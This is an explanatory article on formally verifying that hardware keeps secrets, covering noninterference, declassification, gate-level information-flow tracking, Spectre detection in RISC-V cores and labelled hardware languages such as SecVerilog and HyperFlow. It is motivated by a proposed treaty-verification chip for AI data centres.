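# Formally verified secure processors and hardware information-flow tracking

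## What does it mean to prove that a chip keeps a secret?

Formal verification of secure hardware means proving mathematically that a digital circuit cannot leak protected data and that an outsider cannot use it to alter that data. Researchers developed the methods on processors and cryptographic circuits, but a newer proposal would apply them to arms control for artificial intelligence. For example, two rival states might agree to limit what their AI data centres do, and install a small chip in each one to report whether the limits are being kept. The host, the state whose computers are under inspection, fears that the chip will send out model weights or military data along with the report. The inspector, the state that reads the report, fears that the host has tampered with the chip to make the report false. A proof about the chip's design might satisfy both states. The chip, which its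 proponents call a guarantee processor, exists only as a proposal, but the two fears correspond closely to two properties that researchers have already proved of other designs.

### From source code to silicon

A chip design passes through several forms before it becomes a working chip. Engineers write it in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog, which looks like program source code but describes a circuit whose parts all operate at once. Most of them work at register-transfer level (RTL), where the code specifies the value each register (a small store of bits) will hold after the next clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other tools position the gates and wires to produce the layout, and a factory makes the silicon from the layout.

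The proofs covered here mainly concern the RTL and the netlist. They establish properties of a mathematical model that steps from one state to the next, but they do not show that the physical chip behaves like that model.

Even the higher levels differ in how much there is to check. Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner (2020) point out in their survey *Hardware Information Flow Tracking* that the instruction-level view of a processor includes only the registers, the memory and some status information. RTL adds intermediate values and control registers. The netlist contains every flip-flop, the one-bit stores from which registers are made, including many that no program can read, and any of these flip-flops can hold a secret.

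### Comparing two runs

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, and integrity means that nobody changes it without authority. The host fears a spy and needs confidentiality: the host's secrets must not influence the wire that carries the report more than the treaty allows. The inspector fears a lie and needs integrity, so the host's untrusted commands must not influence the record of what the chip measured. The same mathematics works for both because each requirement limits what one thing can influence in another.

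*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a property called noninterference. It models a system as a state machine in which users issue commands, each command moves the machine to a new state, and a function specifies what each user sees in each state. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from the history would not change anything the second group sees.

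For a circuit, a slightly different form is more convenient. Run the circuit twice from the same starting state with the same public inputs, and change only the secret. Noninterference holds if an observer sees the same thing both times, whatever the public inputs and whichever two secrets one picks. If O(p, s) stands for everything the observer sees when the public inputs are p and the secret is s, the requirement is

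O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

For integrity, let s be the untrusted input and O the trusted data.

Engineers can check an ordinary requirement, such as "this register holds zero after reset", one run at a time, and a single bad run refutes it. A requirement that nothing leaks has to be checked by comparing two runs. If the report line carries the bits 0110 in one run, those bits may be part of a secret, or the line may carry them whatever the secret is, and nobody can tell which from that run alone. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, called this kind of requirement a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs.

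For some hyperproperties, two finite runs are always enough to show a violation. These can be checked by combining two copies of the machine into one larger machine and testing an ordinary one-run requirement on the pair. For secrecy, the requirement is that the observations agree as long as the public inputs agree. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the original machine has the two-run property exactly when the pair has a corresponding one-run property. Tools built for ordinary requirements can therefore handle secrecy too, but a circuit with n bits of state becomes a pair with 2n.

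One of their examples applies to the step from RTL to netlist. A system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h, choosing arbitrarily. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever h is, so by one reasonable definition the system keeps its secret. A more concrete version that always outputs h does only what the original allowed, but it reveals the secret. Narrowing a design this way never breaks an ordinary one-run requirement, but it can break a hyperproperty. Synthesis tools routinely narrow designs where engineers have left a value open. The formula above avoids this problem, provided that the model allows every possible value wherever one was left open, because it requires the observer's view to be the same in every pair of runs.

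### A PIN comparator

It matters what O includes. For example, a circuit might hold a secret four-digit PIN and receive a guess. It compares one digit per clock cycle, from left to right, and stops at the first mismatch. When it stops, it raises a wire marked "done" and outputs "yes" or "no".

Suppose the guess is 7000. If the secret is 7391, the first digit matches and the second doesn't, so the answer comes after two cycles. If the secret is 2391, the first digit doesn't match, so the answer comes after one cycle. In both cases the answer is "no", which is correct.

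An attacker who can count cycles can find the PIN in at most 40 guesses, rather than trying all 10,000 possibilities. The attacker submits 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until a guess takes longer than one cycle, which reveals the first digit after at most ten attempts. The attacker finds the second and third digits the same way, then tries values for the last digit until the answer is "yes".

*Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference*, which Matt Fredrikson wrote for a security course at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a way to measure the leak. It defines the feasible set as all the starting states consistent with what the attacker has seen. For the PIN, this set starts with 10,000 members. If the attacker sees only the answer, a "no" to 7000 leaves 9,999. If the attacker also sees the timing, a "no" after one cycle leaves 9,000 candidates, after two cycles 900, after three 90, and after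 four 9.

Real products have had this flaw. MITRE's *CWE-1254*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, lists a router whose password check stopped at the first wrong character, so remote attackers could work out passwords from differences in response time. The same weakness can affect checks of message authentication codes, the short tags a receiver uses to recognise a genuine message, and there it also threatens integrity. MITRE advises hardware designers to compare the whole string in one operation. Checking all four digits every time would also work for the PIN circuit.

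The original circuit would pass every functional test, because it meets its specification, "answer yes if and only if the guess equals the secret", for every possible guess and secret. Functional correctness restricts only the answer, so it doesn't limit what else an observer can learn while the circuit is computing.

A secrecy proof would also miss the flaw if its model did not include time. The attacker in Fredrikson's notes sees the public variables only before the program starts and after it ends, so the leaky comparator and its repaired version look identical to that attacker. An RTL description is accurate to the clock cycle, an advantage that Hu and colleagues also stress, so O can include the value of the "done" wire in every cycle. A timing channel then appears as a difference between two observations. For a whole processor, researchers also need a leakage contract, which states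 everything in a program's execution that may influence timing. An attacker can also measure power consumption, radiation and heat, which vary with the data too, but an ordinary RTL model contains none of them.

### The answer that has to get out

Even with its timing fixed, the comparator violates noninterference. Given the guess 7391, it outputs "yes" if the secret is 7391 and "no" if the secret is 2391, so the observations differ. No redesign can fix this, because a PIN check must reveal something about the PIN to be useful. Sabelfeld and Sands note in *Declassification* that even a refusal tells the attacker that the guess was wrong. The treaty chip has the same problem, because its purpose is to disclose one fact about otherwise secret activity.

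Declassification is explicit permission to reveal a stated piece of secret-dependent information. The difficulty is to permit that piece and nothing more. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, proposed a condition that stays close to the comparison of two runs. The designer lists the expressions whose values may become public. Noninterference must then hold for every pair of secrets on which those expressions agree. For the comparator the list has one entry, "the guess equals the secret", and the condition becomes

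O(g, s) = O(g, s′) whenever s and s′ both equal the guess g or both differ from it.

The digit-by-digit circuit fails this condition. The secrets 7391 and 2391 both differ from 7000, so the two runs should look alike, but "done" rises in different cycles. A comparator that always takes four cycles satisfies the condition.

Proving that a chip releases no more than its policy permits is useful only to the extent that the policy is well chosen. Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish four aspects of a release: what is released, who controls it, where in the system it happens, and when. They show how a rule about one aspect can fail because it leaves out another. Suppose a rule lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number at each purchase but doesn't restrict who picks the digits. An attacker can pick different digits each time and assemble the whole number.

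Repeated PIN guesses have a similar effect. Fredrikson gives a one-line loop that tries every PIN in turn and recovers the secret from permitted answers alone. He also presents a theorem by Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith, which shows that no deterministic program restricted to such equality tests can always recover a k-bit secret in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with k. This limit is reassuring for a 128-bit key, but a four-digit PIN has so few possible values that the device should lock after a few wrong guesses.

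Allowing a chip to release "the encrypted secret" causes a less obvious problem, because a circuit that published the secret in the clear would also pass. The condition compares only runs whose permitted releases match, and under a fixed key, two secrets with the same ciphertext must be identical. It would therefore never compare runs with different secrets. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this loophole and explain that the model does not account for how hard a cipher is to invert. A chip that sends encrypted reports therefore needs a cryptographic argument in addition to the proof about its circuit.

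### Tests, searches and proofs

A test shows what a circuit does only for the inputs tried. Engineers could test the PIN comparator on every combination of 10,000 guesses and 10,000 secrets, which would take 100 million runs of at most four cycles each. If the circuit starts afresh for each guess, this complete set of tests amounts to a proof. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to test, so tests of real designs cover only a sample of cases. Fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of unusual inputs, is a good way to find bugs, but a fuzzing campaign that finds none does not prove that none exist.

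A model checker automatically searches the possible states of a design, treating the inputs as unknowns. When it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample that an engineer can replay. Given two copies of the leaky comparator and the condition above, it could return the guess 7000 with the secrets 7391 and 2391, and show that the two "done" wires differ after one cycle.

A bounded model check covers all inputs (within the stated assumptions) but only a fixed number of clock cycles, so a clean result does not rule out later errors. MIT's *CPU Verification Lab* (2026), a student exercise, illustrates this, although it concerns functional correctness and not secrecy. Students compare a small pipelined processor with a simpler specification that executes one instruction per cycle. As a warm-up, they put a deliberate error into the specification. The error causes a mismatch in the sixth cycle,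 so a five-cycle search misses it and the tool returns "unknown". A ten-cycle search also finds a real bug in the processor's adder. Once the students have disabled that bug and completed the specification, the same method can expose a backdoor, an illegal instruction that should cause an exception but does not. With both flaws disabled, a ten-cycle search takes about five minutes on a server and finds no errors. The tool still returns "unknown" because an error could appear in the eleventh cycle.

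Assumptions matter as much as the bound. The exercise restricts the search to programs that write only to the first four registers, which keeps the search fast but leaves all other programs unchecked. MIT forbids students to add their own assumptions, because a strong enough assumption rules out every difficult case and makes the proof trivial. The specification can also be wrong, and some counterexamples come from mistakes in what the students wrote rather than in the processor.

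An unbounded proof covers every cycle, however long the device runs. It usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at reset, stays true from each cycle to the next, and implies the desired property. The repaired comparator is simple enough to prove secure by hand. It has a counter and a flag that is set when a digit doesn't match, and it keeps both output wires low until the counter reaches four. The proof compares two copies that receive the same guess and whose secrets either both equal the guess or both differ from it. The invariant is that the two counters are equal and each flag is set exactly when its copy has found a mismatch.

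At reset, both counters are zero and both flags are down, so the invariant holds. Each cycle adds one to both counters, whatever the digits are, and each flag goes up if its copy meets a mismatch, so the invariant still holds. "Done" therefore rises in both copies in the same cycle. By then each flag records whether the guess was wrong, and we assumed that the two copies agree on that, so the observations are the same. The argument doesn't depend on there being only 10,000 PINs, and with a longer counter it works for a key of any length. Some model checkers can find invariants without help, though on a large design they may run out of time or memory first.

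With a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person supplies the argument and the program checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. This suits statements that no exhaustive search could settle, such as those about memories of any size or about the mathematics itself. For example, researchers used Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, to check several of Clarkson and Schneider's theorems. A finished proof gives the strongest kind of conclusion, but it takes a great deal of skilled labour. If the person can't finish the proof, they don't know whether the design is flawed or only the argument.

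A security type system builds the check into the language used to write the program or circuit. The designer labels each variable as secret or public, and the compiler rejects any line through which a secret might influence something public. Sabelfeld and Myers note that the guarantee is typically noninterference. Once the type system's inventors have proved that every design it accepts has this property, acceptance counts as an unbounded proof, obtained about as fast as the code compiles. A rejection doesn't prove that a design leaks, because the rules go by the form of each line and reject many harmless designs. They also reject any design that has to release some information about a secret. Fredrikson's one-line PIN program fails because it sets a public variable inside a branch that depends on the PIN. It passes only after the language gains a construct for declassification.

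### What stands around the proof

In a real device, protection depends on software as well as circuits. An enclave is a region of memory and computation isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In principle, an inspector's program could run in an enclave on the host's computer without the host being able to read or change it. An attestation is a device's signed statement about what software and hardware it is running. A remote inspector would need one to know that the enclave is running the agreed program.

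The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a proved guarantee to hold in practice. Even for the PIN comparator, it includes the choice of what goes into O, the rule that permits the "yes" or "no", the software that checked the proof, the factory and, if the proof was about the RTL, the synthesis tool. The proof means that people no longer have to take the comparator's own RTL on trust, but they must trust the proof's assumptions instead.

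Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model satisfies the requirement. They considered only the last stage purely mathematical, and their model excluded anything users might learn by means outside the system. Rival states would have to negotiate the first stage. The host and inspector would need to agree on exactly which facts the chip may disclose, because without that agreement there is no requirement to prove.

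## How is a secret followed through logic gates?

Proving secrecy by comparing two runs takes two copies of the circuit. Gate-level information-flow tracking (GLIFT) uses one copy and gives each wire in the netlist a taint bit, which is 1 if the wire's value may depend on data the engineer has marked and 0 if it cannot. The method comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues used it to build a small processor (*Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, 2009). To check confidentiality, an engineer marks the secret inputs and looks for taint on the public outputs. To check integrity, the engineer marks the untrusted inputs and looks for taint in the trusted registers.

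Working with gates makes indirect leaks easier to see. Suppose y starts at 0 and a program runs "if x is 1, set y to 1". If x is 0, the program leaves y alone, but anyone who sees that y is still 0 learns that x was 0. A tracker that follows only copied data misses this leak. In the netlist, the "if" becomes a few gates with x as one of their inputs, so x's influence on y travels along wires and can be tracked. A "done" signal is also a wire, so the same method covers timing leaks.

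### The rule for one gate

Earlier hardware trackers tainted the result of an operation whenever any of its inputs was tainted. This is safe, but it raises too many false alarms. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. If a is an untainted 0, the output is 0 whatever b is, so the output reveals nothing about b. If a is an untainted 1, the output is a copy of b and should have b's taint.

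When both inputs are tainted, the output is tainted too. This holds even if both happen to be 0, when changing either one alone would make no difference, because changing both would turn the output into 1. Writing · for "and" and + for "or", the complete rule for the output's taint is

o_t = a·b_t + b·a_t + a_t·b_t.

When a = 0, a_t = 0 and b_t = 1, all three products are 0, so the untainted 0 on a keeps b's taint from reaching the output.

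The same test determines every gate's rule. For each combination of input values and taints (16 for a two-input gate), the output is tainted if some change to the tainted inputs would change it. An untainted 1 blocks taint at an OR gate, just as an untainted 0 does at an AND gate. A NOT gate always passes taint through, and so does an exclusive-OR gate, because flipping either input alone flips its output.

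The repaired PIN comparator shows why blocking is useful. An AND gate can hold back the answer by combining the comparison result with a signal that becomes 1 when the counter reaches four. The comparison result is tainted because it depends on the PIN, but the counter is not. Until the count is complete, the signal is an untainted 0, which keeps the answer wire untainted. In the last cycle the signal becomes 1 and the answer becomes tainted, as it should. The "done" wire never becomes tainted because it depends only on the counter, whereas in the original, leaky comparator it is tainted from the first cycle.

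The designer must still declassify the tainted answer. A taint bit records whether a wire may depend on the secret, but not how much of the secret the wire reveals, so the bit would be the same if the wire carried the PIN itself.

Blocking also lets a circuit recover from taint. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a one-bit counter that flips every cycle and returns to 0 on a reset. Under the older rule, a tainted counter stays tainted forever, because each new value depends on the last. Under the GLIFT rule, an untainted reset sets the counter to an untainted 0.

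If taint never reaches an output, noninterference holds. Two runs that differ only in their tainted inputs start out agreeing on every untainted wire. A gate's output is untainted only if no change to its tainted inputs could alter it, so the runs also agree on every untainted gate output and, after the next clock tick, on every untainted register. The same reasoning applies to each later cycle. A tool that checks one run at a time can therefore prove secrecy by proving that an output's taint is always 0. However, an output can be tainted without leaking anything.

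### A false alarm

A whole processor has too many input combinations to work through them all. The UCSB prototype had 769 bits of state, so a complete table would have needed roughly 2⁷⁶⁹ rows. Tools instead give each gate its own tracking logic and connect that logic the same way the gates are connected. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of gates, but the tracking sometimes marks a signal as carrying secret information when it doesn't.

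One example is a two-way selector, or multiplexer, which outputs data input a when its select signal s is 1 and data input b when s is 0. Engineers can build it from two AND gates, which compute s·a and (not s)·b, and an OR gate that combines their outputs.

Let a and b both be an untainted 1, and let s be tainted. The output is 1 whichever input s selects, so it carries no information about s. But the first AND gate has an untainted 1 on one side, so its output copies s and is tainted. The second AND gate's output copies "not s" and is tainted too. Both inputs to the OR gate are therefore tainted, so its output is marked as tainted.

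Each rule is correct for its own gate. The mistake comes from treating the OR gate's two inputs as independent. The output would change if both could be 0, but one is always the opposite of the other, so the output is always 1. If a and b are both an untainted 0, the AND gates block the taint and there is no false alarm.

Hu, Oberg and colleagues (2011), in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, compared the exact formula for the selector's taint with the formula produced by tracking gate by gate. The gate-by-gate formula has one extra term, a·b·s_t, which is the case above. They removed the error by adding a third AND gate that computes a·b and feeds the OR gate. This gate doesn't change the selector's output, but when a and b are both 1, it supplies an untainted 1 that blocks the taint. They also proved that gate-by-gate tracking becomes exact for any function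 if the circuit includes all redundant terms of this kind.

Hardware engineers already knew that these terms prevent glitches. When s changes in a physical selector, one AND gate may switch off slightly before the other switches on, and the output briefly drops to 0. The alarm is false in a model that records only the value at each clock tick, but a real chip might briefly reveal that s changed.

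### Why exact tracking is hard

Exact tracking has to determine whether any change to the tainted inputs would change the output. This is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. Exact tracking can decide satisfiability if the formula is built as a circuit with all its inputs tainted and set to 0. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable. If the output is 0, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the output is tainted. No known method solves satisfiability quickly in every case. In their survey, Hu and colleagues class exact tracking as NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

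Exact tracking logic can be hard to derive even for small circuits. In the 2011 experiments, deriving it by trying every combination took almost two hours for a four-bit arithmetic unit with ten inputs, while the gate-by-gate method took 0.23 seconds. Adding all the redundant terms first gave exact logic for the same unit in 0.43 seconds, but the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the researchers' software could not handle the larger circuits. For a DES encryption circuit with 256 inputs and about 3,000 gates, only the gate-by-gate method worked, and it finished in under three seconds.

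This shortcut often lost little precision. For the final carry of a four-bit adder, exact logic reported taint for 79.4% of all combinations of values and taints, and gate-by-gate logic for 86.9%. For some other outputs, the two figures were equal. But even occasional false alarms can make an analysis useless, because taint spreads. If the circuit that controls a design's sequence of steps becomes tainted, everything else may become tainted within a few cycles. Hu and colleagues therefore needed precise logic for the selectors in their secure processor, although they could accept less precise logic elsewhere.

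Engineers can also deliberately make the rules less precise. Ignoring the value of a shortens the AND rule to o_t = b_t + b·a_t. An untainted 0 on b still blocks taint, but an untainted 0 on a no longer does. Ignoring the value of b as well gives o_t = a_t + b_t, the rule older trackers used. Each simplification makes the logic smaller and adds false alarms, but never hides a flow. If a less precise check finds no taint at the output, then no secret flows there, so engineers need the more precise rules only when the check finds taint.

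### In the chip or before manufacture

The tracking logic can be built into the finished chip or exist only in the tools that check the design. UCSB's project page *Understanding Information Flow in Real Hardware with GLIFT* mentions both uses.

Tracking in a running chip takes up space. In the 2009 processor, which the researchers ran on a reprogrammable chip, it increased the area by 70% but lowered the maximum clock rate only slightly, from 131 to 129 MHz. The overhead is much greater for other circuits, such as the DES circuit, where the tracking logic alone was about five times as large as the original and about 50% slower.

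In return, the chip tracks the actual values as it runs and can react when taint reaches somewhere it should not. But it can detect a leak only in the current execution and gives no assurance about other programs or inputs. A buyer who wants to know beforehand that the device cannot leak needs a different kind of check.

To analyze a design before manufacture, engineers add the tracking logic to the netlist in a simulator or formal tool. They leave it out of the product, so it doesn't raise the manufacturing cost. A proof requires an unbounded check, because simulation tests only the chosen inputs.

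### Processors that keep taint contained

Adding GLIFT to an ordinary processor soon taints almost everything. The cause is the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. When a program branches on a tainted value, that value controls the selector that chooses the next address, so the program counter becomes tainted. It stays tainted because each address depends on the one before. The program counter also determines which instruction runs and which register receives the result, so all the registers become tainted.

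Tiwari and colleagues describe a three-line program in which a branch on x either skips or executes an instruction that sets register R1. The program then sets R2 to 1 in either case, but the time at which R2 changes depends on whether the processor skipped the earlier instruction, so it reveals information about x. Because this flow is real, removing it requires changing the processor rather than improving the tracking.

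The 2009 processor has no conditional branches. The program executes the instructions for both outcomes, and a one-bit register called a predicate determines whether the processor keeps each result. If the predicate is tainted, the destination register becomes tainted whether or not its value changes, but the program counter does not become tainted. Each loop runs a fixed number of times, set in the program. Programs can use only fixed memory addresses and addresses that advance with a loop. If they could use a computed value as an address, writing to a tainted address would taint the whole memory, because any location might have changed.

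These restrictions make table lookups very slow. AES encryption, for example, replaces each of 16 bytes with an entry from a table of 256. An ordinary processor uses the byte as an address and fetches the entry directly. The GLIFT processor must go through all 256 entries and keep the one it needs. The researchers counted the instructions executed by five programs on their design and on Nios, a commercial processor for reprogrammable chips.

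| Program | Nios | GLIFT processor |
|---|---:|---:|
| AES encryption | 12,807 | 1,082,207 |
| Network protocol controller | 441 | 3,322 |
| Bubble sort | 20,621 | 30,358 |
| MD5 hash | 1,226 | 1,431 |
| RSA encryption | 44,880 | 39,297 |

AES needed about 85 times as many instructions, while RSA, which is mostly arithmetic, needed slightly fewer. The smaller differences mean little, because the researchers wrote the GLIFT versions by hand and compiled the Nios versions from C.

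The designers also deliberately removed programmers' ability to run a computation of unknown length. Dorothy and Peter Denning had shown in 1977 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether information flows from one variable to another, because such a procedure would also decide whether any given program stops. A machine that permits only bounded computations avoids this problem. Tiwari and colleagues conceded that their processor was "bigger, slower, harder to program, and computationally less powerful" than a conventional one.

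Later in 2009 the group proposed execution leases, which relax some of these restrictions. A lease gives untrusted code a fixed range of memory and a fixed number of clock cycles. Within those limits the code can branch on tainted values and taint the program counter. When the time runs out, the hardware takes back control and loads an untainted address into the program counter. An untainted timer triggers this load, so the load clears the taint, as the reset does in the one-bit counter. A lease can contain smaller leases.

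But every piece of work needed a hard time limit, which doesn't suit open-ended tasks or tasks of varying length. Caches and branch predictors were difficult to include because they make timing vary, and programs with different levels of trust had no easily verified way to communicate. The design still tracked taint at run time, which added as much as three times the hardware of the underlying processor.

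Tiwari, Oberg and colleagues (2011) moved the analysis to the design stage in *Crafting a Usable Microkernel, Processor, and I/O System*. Their prototype had a pipelined processor with caches, a connection to external devices, and a microkernel (a very small operating system that divides the machine among programs). The prototype's hardware used a quarter of the area of the group's earlier, more restrictive design and ran at twice the clock rate.

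The microkernel controls a small part of the processor that sets how long each program runs and which memory and part of the cache it can use. Whatever address a program requests, the hardware replaces the leading bits of the cache address with the program's partition number. The register that holds this number is untainted, so a tainted address can affect only the program's own part of the cache.

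Any proof about this system had to cover programs that nobody had written yet, so the researchers replaced every unknown bit with a symbol, *, that stands for either 0 or 1. They also replaced the gates with logic that can calculate with *. For example, 0 AND * is 0, but 1 AND * is *. Following the microkernel through this modified circuit covers every program that users might load. The system had about 50,000 gates and 133 kilobytes of state, and the researchers specified only 3,264 bits of that state, about 0.3%. They assumed an attacker controlled all the untrusted inputs and every unspecified bit.

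Under that assumption, they verified in the gate-level design that the hardware and microkernel together obey a chosen information-flow policy, including for timing. The result does not cover power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, and it does not show that the system works properly. For example, the microkernel should save register values when it switches between programs and restore them later. The analysis checks only that this causes no forbidden flow, so a microkernel that restored the wrong values could still pass.

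Programmers got back caches, open-ended tasks and communication, but untrusted programs still cannot influence the schedule or the boundaries between partitions. In the confidentiality version, the schedule must not depend on secrets either, so a program cannot receive extra time when its secret data requires more work.

The group has since applied the method to other hardware. UCSB's *GLIFT at a High Level* lists cache controllers, USB hubs and on-chip networks as well as processors.

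### Looking for Spectre in 2026

Some newer tools avoid splitting a design into single gates. CellIFT tracks taint through larger building blocks, and some hardware languages check flows in the source code. But researchers still use gate-level tracking to find flaws in parts of large processors. In *Information-flow-analysis-based detection of spectre vulnerabilities in RISC-V processors*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined SonicBOOM, an open-source academic processor from Berkeley, and Xuantie-910, a commercial one from Alibaba. Both are based on RISC-V, an open instruction set.

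Spectre is a family of attacks disclosed in 2018. A fast processor guesses which way a branch will go and executes instructions ahead of time. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but data it loaded may remain in the cache. An attacker can induce a wrong guess that makes the processor load a secret and use it to choose another address to load. The attacker then works out the secret by measuring which addresses load quickly.

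Tang and colleagues turned the relevant parts of each processor into netlists, added GLIFT logic automatically and used a commercial formal tool to check three requirements: a load that the processor executes on a guess must pass its permission check, it must not change the cache, and the cache must return to its earlier state after a wrong guess. Both processors violated all three. The two cache requirements are strict enough that any processor that lets such loads fill an ordinary cache will violate them.

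To test the permission check on SonicBOOM, the researchers tainted the signal that reports a forbidden access and, unusually, required the taint to reach the signal that sends out the memory request. It did not. GLIFT never misses a flow in its model, so this is strong evidence that the forbidden-access signal was not holding the request back, at least in the clock cycle under examination. If the taint had arrived, the result would have been harder to interpret, because it could have been a false alarm like the selector's.

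The violations alone did not show that an attacker could steal anything, so the researchers used the tool's counterexamples to construct eight attacks, four on each processor, and recovered secrets in simulation. At an assumed clock rate of 100 MHz, the attacks on SonicBOOM extracted between 5 and about 2,070 bytes per second, and those on Xuantie-910 extracted between 129 and 345.

The analysis covered only the load-store unit and the data cache. It found flaws, but even if both units had passed, the rest of the processor could still have leaked secrets.

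## How are leaks found or ruled out in a chip's source code?

Gate-level tracking starts from a netlist, after a synthesis tool has broken every addition and comparison into many gates. At register-transfer level the design still consists of whole operations, so there are fewer parts to check, and engineers can trace a leak to the line of code that causes it. They can write the design in a language with security labels, whose compiler rejects any line that might leak, or they can write ordinary Verilog and let a tool add taint logic. If the compiler accepts the labeled design, that counts as a proof. Taint logic can also lead to a proof if engineers check it with a formal tool, but simulating it only tests the design.

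### Labels in the hardware language

Caisson (2011) was an early language of this kind. Hu and colleagues explain in their survey that a Caisson designer describes the circuit as a state machine, and the compiler checks all the labels before manufacture. A register for secrets cannot also hold public data, so a processor that handles both must divide or duplicate its resources, which makes the chip larger.

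Sapper (2014) checks what it can in advance and inserts extra hardware to check the rest as the chip runs. The same register can then hold secret data at one moment and public data at another, which saves chip area. The inserted hardware blocks any forbidden flow, so a design mistake causes a malfunction instead of a leak.

SecVerilog, developed at Cornell University and also published in 2014, allows sharing without run-time tracking. It adds labels to ordinary Verilog, such as {L} for low (public) and {H} for high (secret), and a label can depend on the value of another signal. For example, suppose a buffer sometimes holds public data and sometimes secret data, and a one-bit register called "mode" records which. In slightly simplified notation, the declarations would be:

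```
reg       {L}          mode;     // 0 = public, 1 = secret
reg [7:0] {Lab(mode)}  buffer;   // Lab(0) = L, Lab(1) = H
reg [7:0] {L}          report;   // always public
```

The compiler accepts this line:

```
if (mode == 0) report <= buffer;
```

It rejects this one:

```
report <= buffer;
```

The accepted line copies the buffer only when mode is 0, when the buffer's label is L, the same as the report's. The rejected line might run when mode is 1, which would copy a secret into the report. The compiler uses an automatic logic solver to check whether any value of mode would let a line copy secret data into a public register, so the chip itself needs no taint bits.

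The compiler also looks at the conditions under which a line runs. The leaky PIN comparator might contain the line

```
if (mismatch) done <= 1;
```

where "mismatch" is secret and "done" is public. The line copies no secret data, but the secret determines whether the line takes effect, so the compiler rejects it. The repaired version, "if (count == 4) done <= 1", passes because the counter is public. Each assignment takes effect at a particular clock tick, so the same rule excludes timing leaks down to a single cycle.

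The compiler does the checking, so the main work in using SecVerilog is redesigning the circuit until it passes. Its developers tried it on a processor with the MIPS instruction set, extended with two instructions for setting timing labels, and reported little effect on power, speed or area.

Changing a label can expose a secret, a problem that Hu and colleagues call implicit downgrading. Suppose the buffer holds a secret and mode changes from 1 to 0. The label now marks the contents as public, so the accepted line above would copy the secret into the report. Earlier languages added enforcement hardware that the designer had not written. Ferraiuolo, Hua and colleagues (2017), in *Secure Information Flow Verification with Mutable Dependent Types*, object that such hardware can stop a design from working properly and make it less efficient. Their successor to SecVerilog explicitly represents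 the step from one clock cycle to the next, so the compiler can compare a register's next contents with its next label. In the example, the designer would have to overwrite the buffer at the same clock tick that mode changes. The researchers used the language to write and check a pipelined processor with several privilege levels and instructions that switch between them.

In *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow Analysis*, Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues (2017) applied a labelled language to a mechanism like those in commercial chips. Ferraiuolo's thesis, *Timing-Safe, Hardware-Level Information Flow Control*, describes a prototype of Arm's TrustZone, which separates a processor's security-critical software from everything else. According to the thesis, TrustZone lacks sufficiently general policies, limits on the release of information,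 and protection against timing attacks. The group intended its next processor to provide all three.

### HyperFlow, a complete processor

*HyperFlow* (Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) extends Rocket, an open-source RISC-V processor, with security labels. It is a research prototype, but it has the features needed to run an operating system, including caches, virtual memory, branch prediction and a floating-point unit, and it passes all of Rocket's instruction and application tests.

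HyperFlow is written in ChiselFlow, a labelled version of the hardware language Chisel. Designers label only the inputs and outputs of each module, and the compiler infers the labels of the wires inside. Designers write their code in Scala, a large general-purpose programming language. ChiselFlow translates the design into a small intermediate language and does all its checking there, so Scala is not part of the trusted computing base.

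On HyperFlow, trusted software sets the security policy while the machine is running. Every process, register and memory page has a label with one part for confidentiality and one for integrity. Each part is a short string of bits, which the hardware can compare quickly. The researchers' test program involves a taxpayer, Bob, and a tax preparer who do not trust each other. One simple encoding gives each of them one bit, 1000 for Bob and 0100 for the preparer. Data that is secret to both has confidentiality 1100. A process can read a page only if it has all of the page's confidentiality bits, and similar rules govern integrity, writing and branching. If an instruction would break a rule, the processor skips it without reporting an error, because an error message could itself carry information.

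Bob has to let the preparer see his figures, so the confidentiality of the data must change from 1000 to 0100. HyperFlow allows a declassification only if, at every position in the labels,

c ≤ max(c′, min(i_p, i_d)),

where c and c′ are the data's confidentiality before and after, i_p is the integrity of the process and i_d is the integrity of the data. With one bit per person, this means that a process can remove someone's confidentiality bit only if both the process and the data have that person's integrity bit. Bob's process has integrity 1000, so it can remove his bit. The preparer's process has integrity 0100, so it can remove the preparer's bit from the finished tax form and let Bob read it, but it cannot remove Bob's bit and publish his figures.

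This condition concerns who controls a release, the aspect neglected in the earlier example of a shop that logs credit card digits. A matching condition applies to endorsement, which raises the integrity of data. Suppose a malicious program cannot read the stored PIN but can copy it to where the comparator expects a guess. If trusted code endorsed that value as a genuine guess, the comparator would output "yes". HyperFlow therefore forbids endorsing data that its supplier could write but not read. The researchers call a release or endorsement that meets both conditions nonmalleable.

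Label checking exposed some timing channels that HyperFlow's designers had not expected. One was in the store buffer, where data waits to enter the cache. When the buffer is full, the processor stalls, so one process can learn from a delay what another has recently written. HyperFlow now gives every buffer entry the same label and empties the buffer before the processor moves to a less secret level. The designers had also planned to update register labels automatically after each instruction, but secret-dependent signals can control when that update happens. Programs must therefore change labels with explicit instructions.

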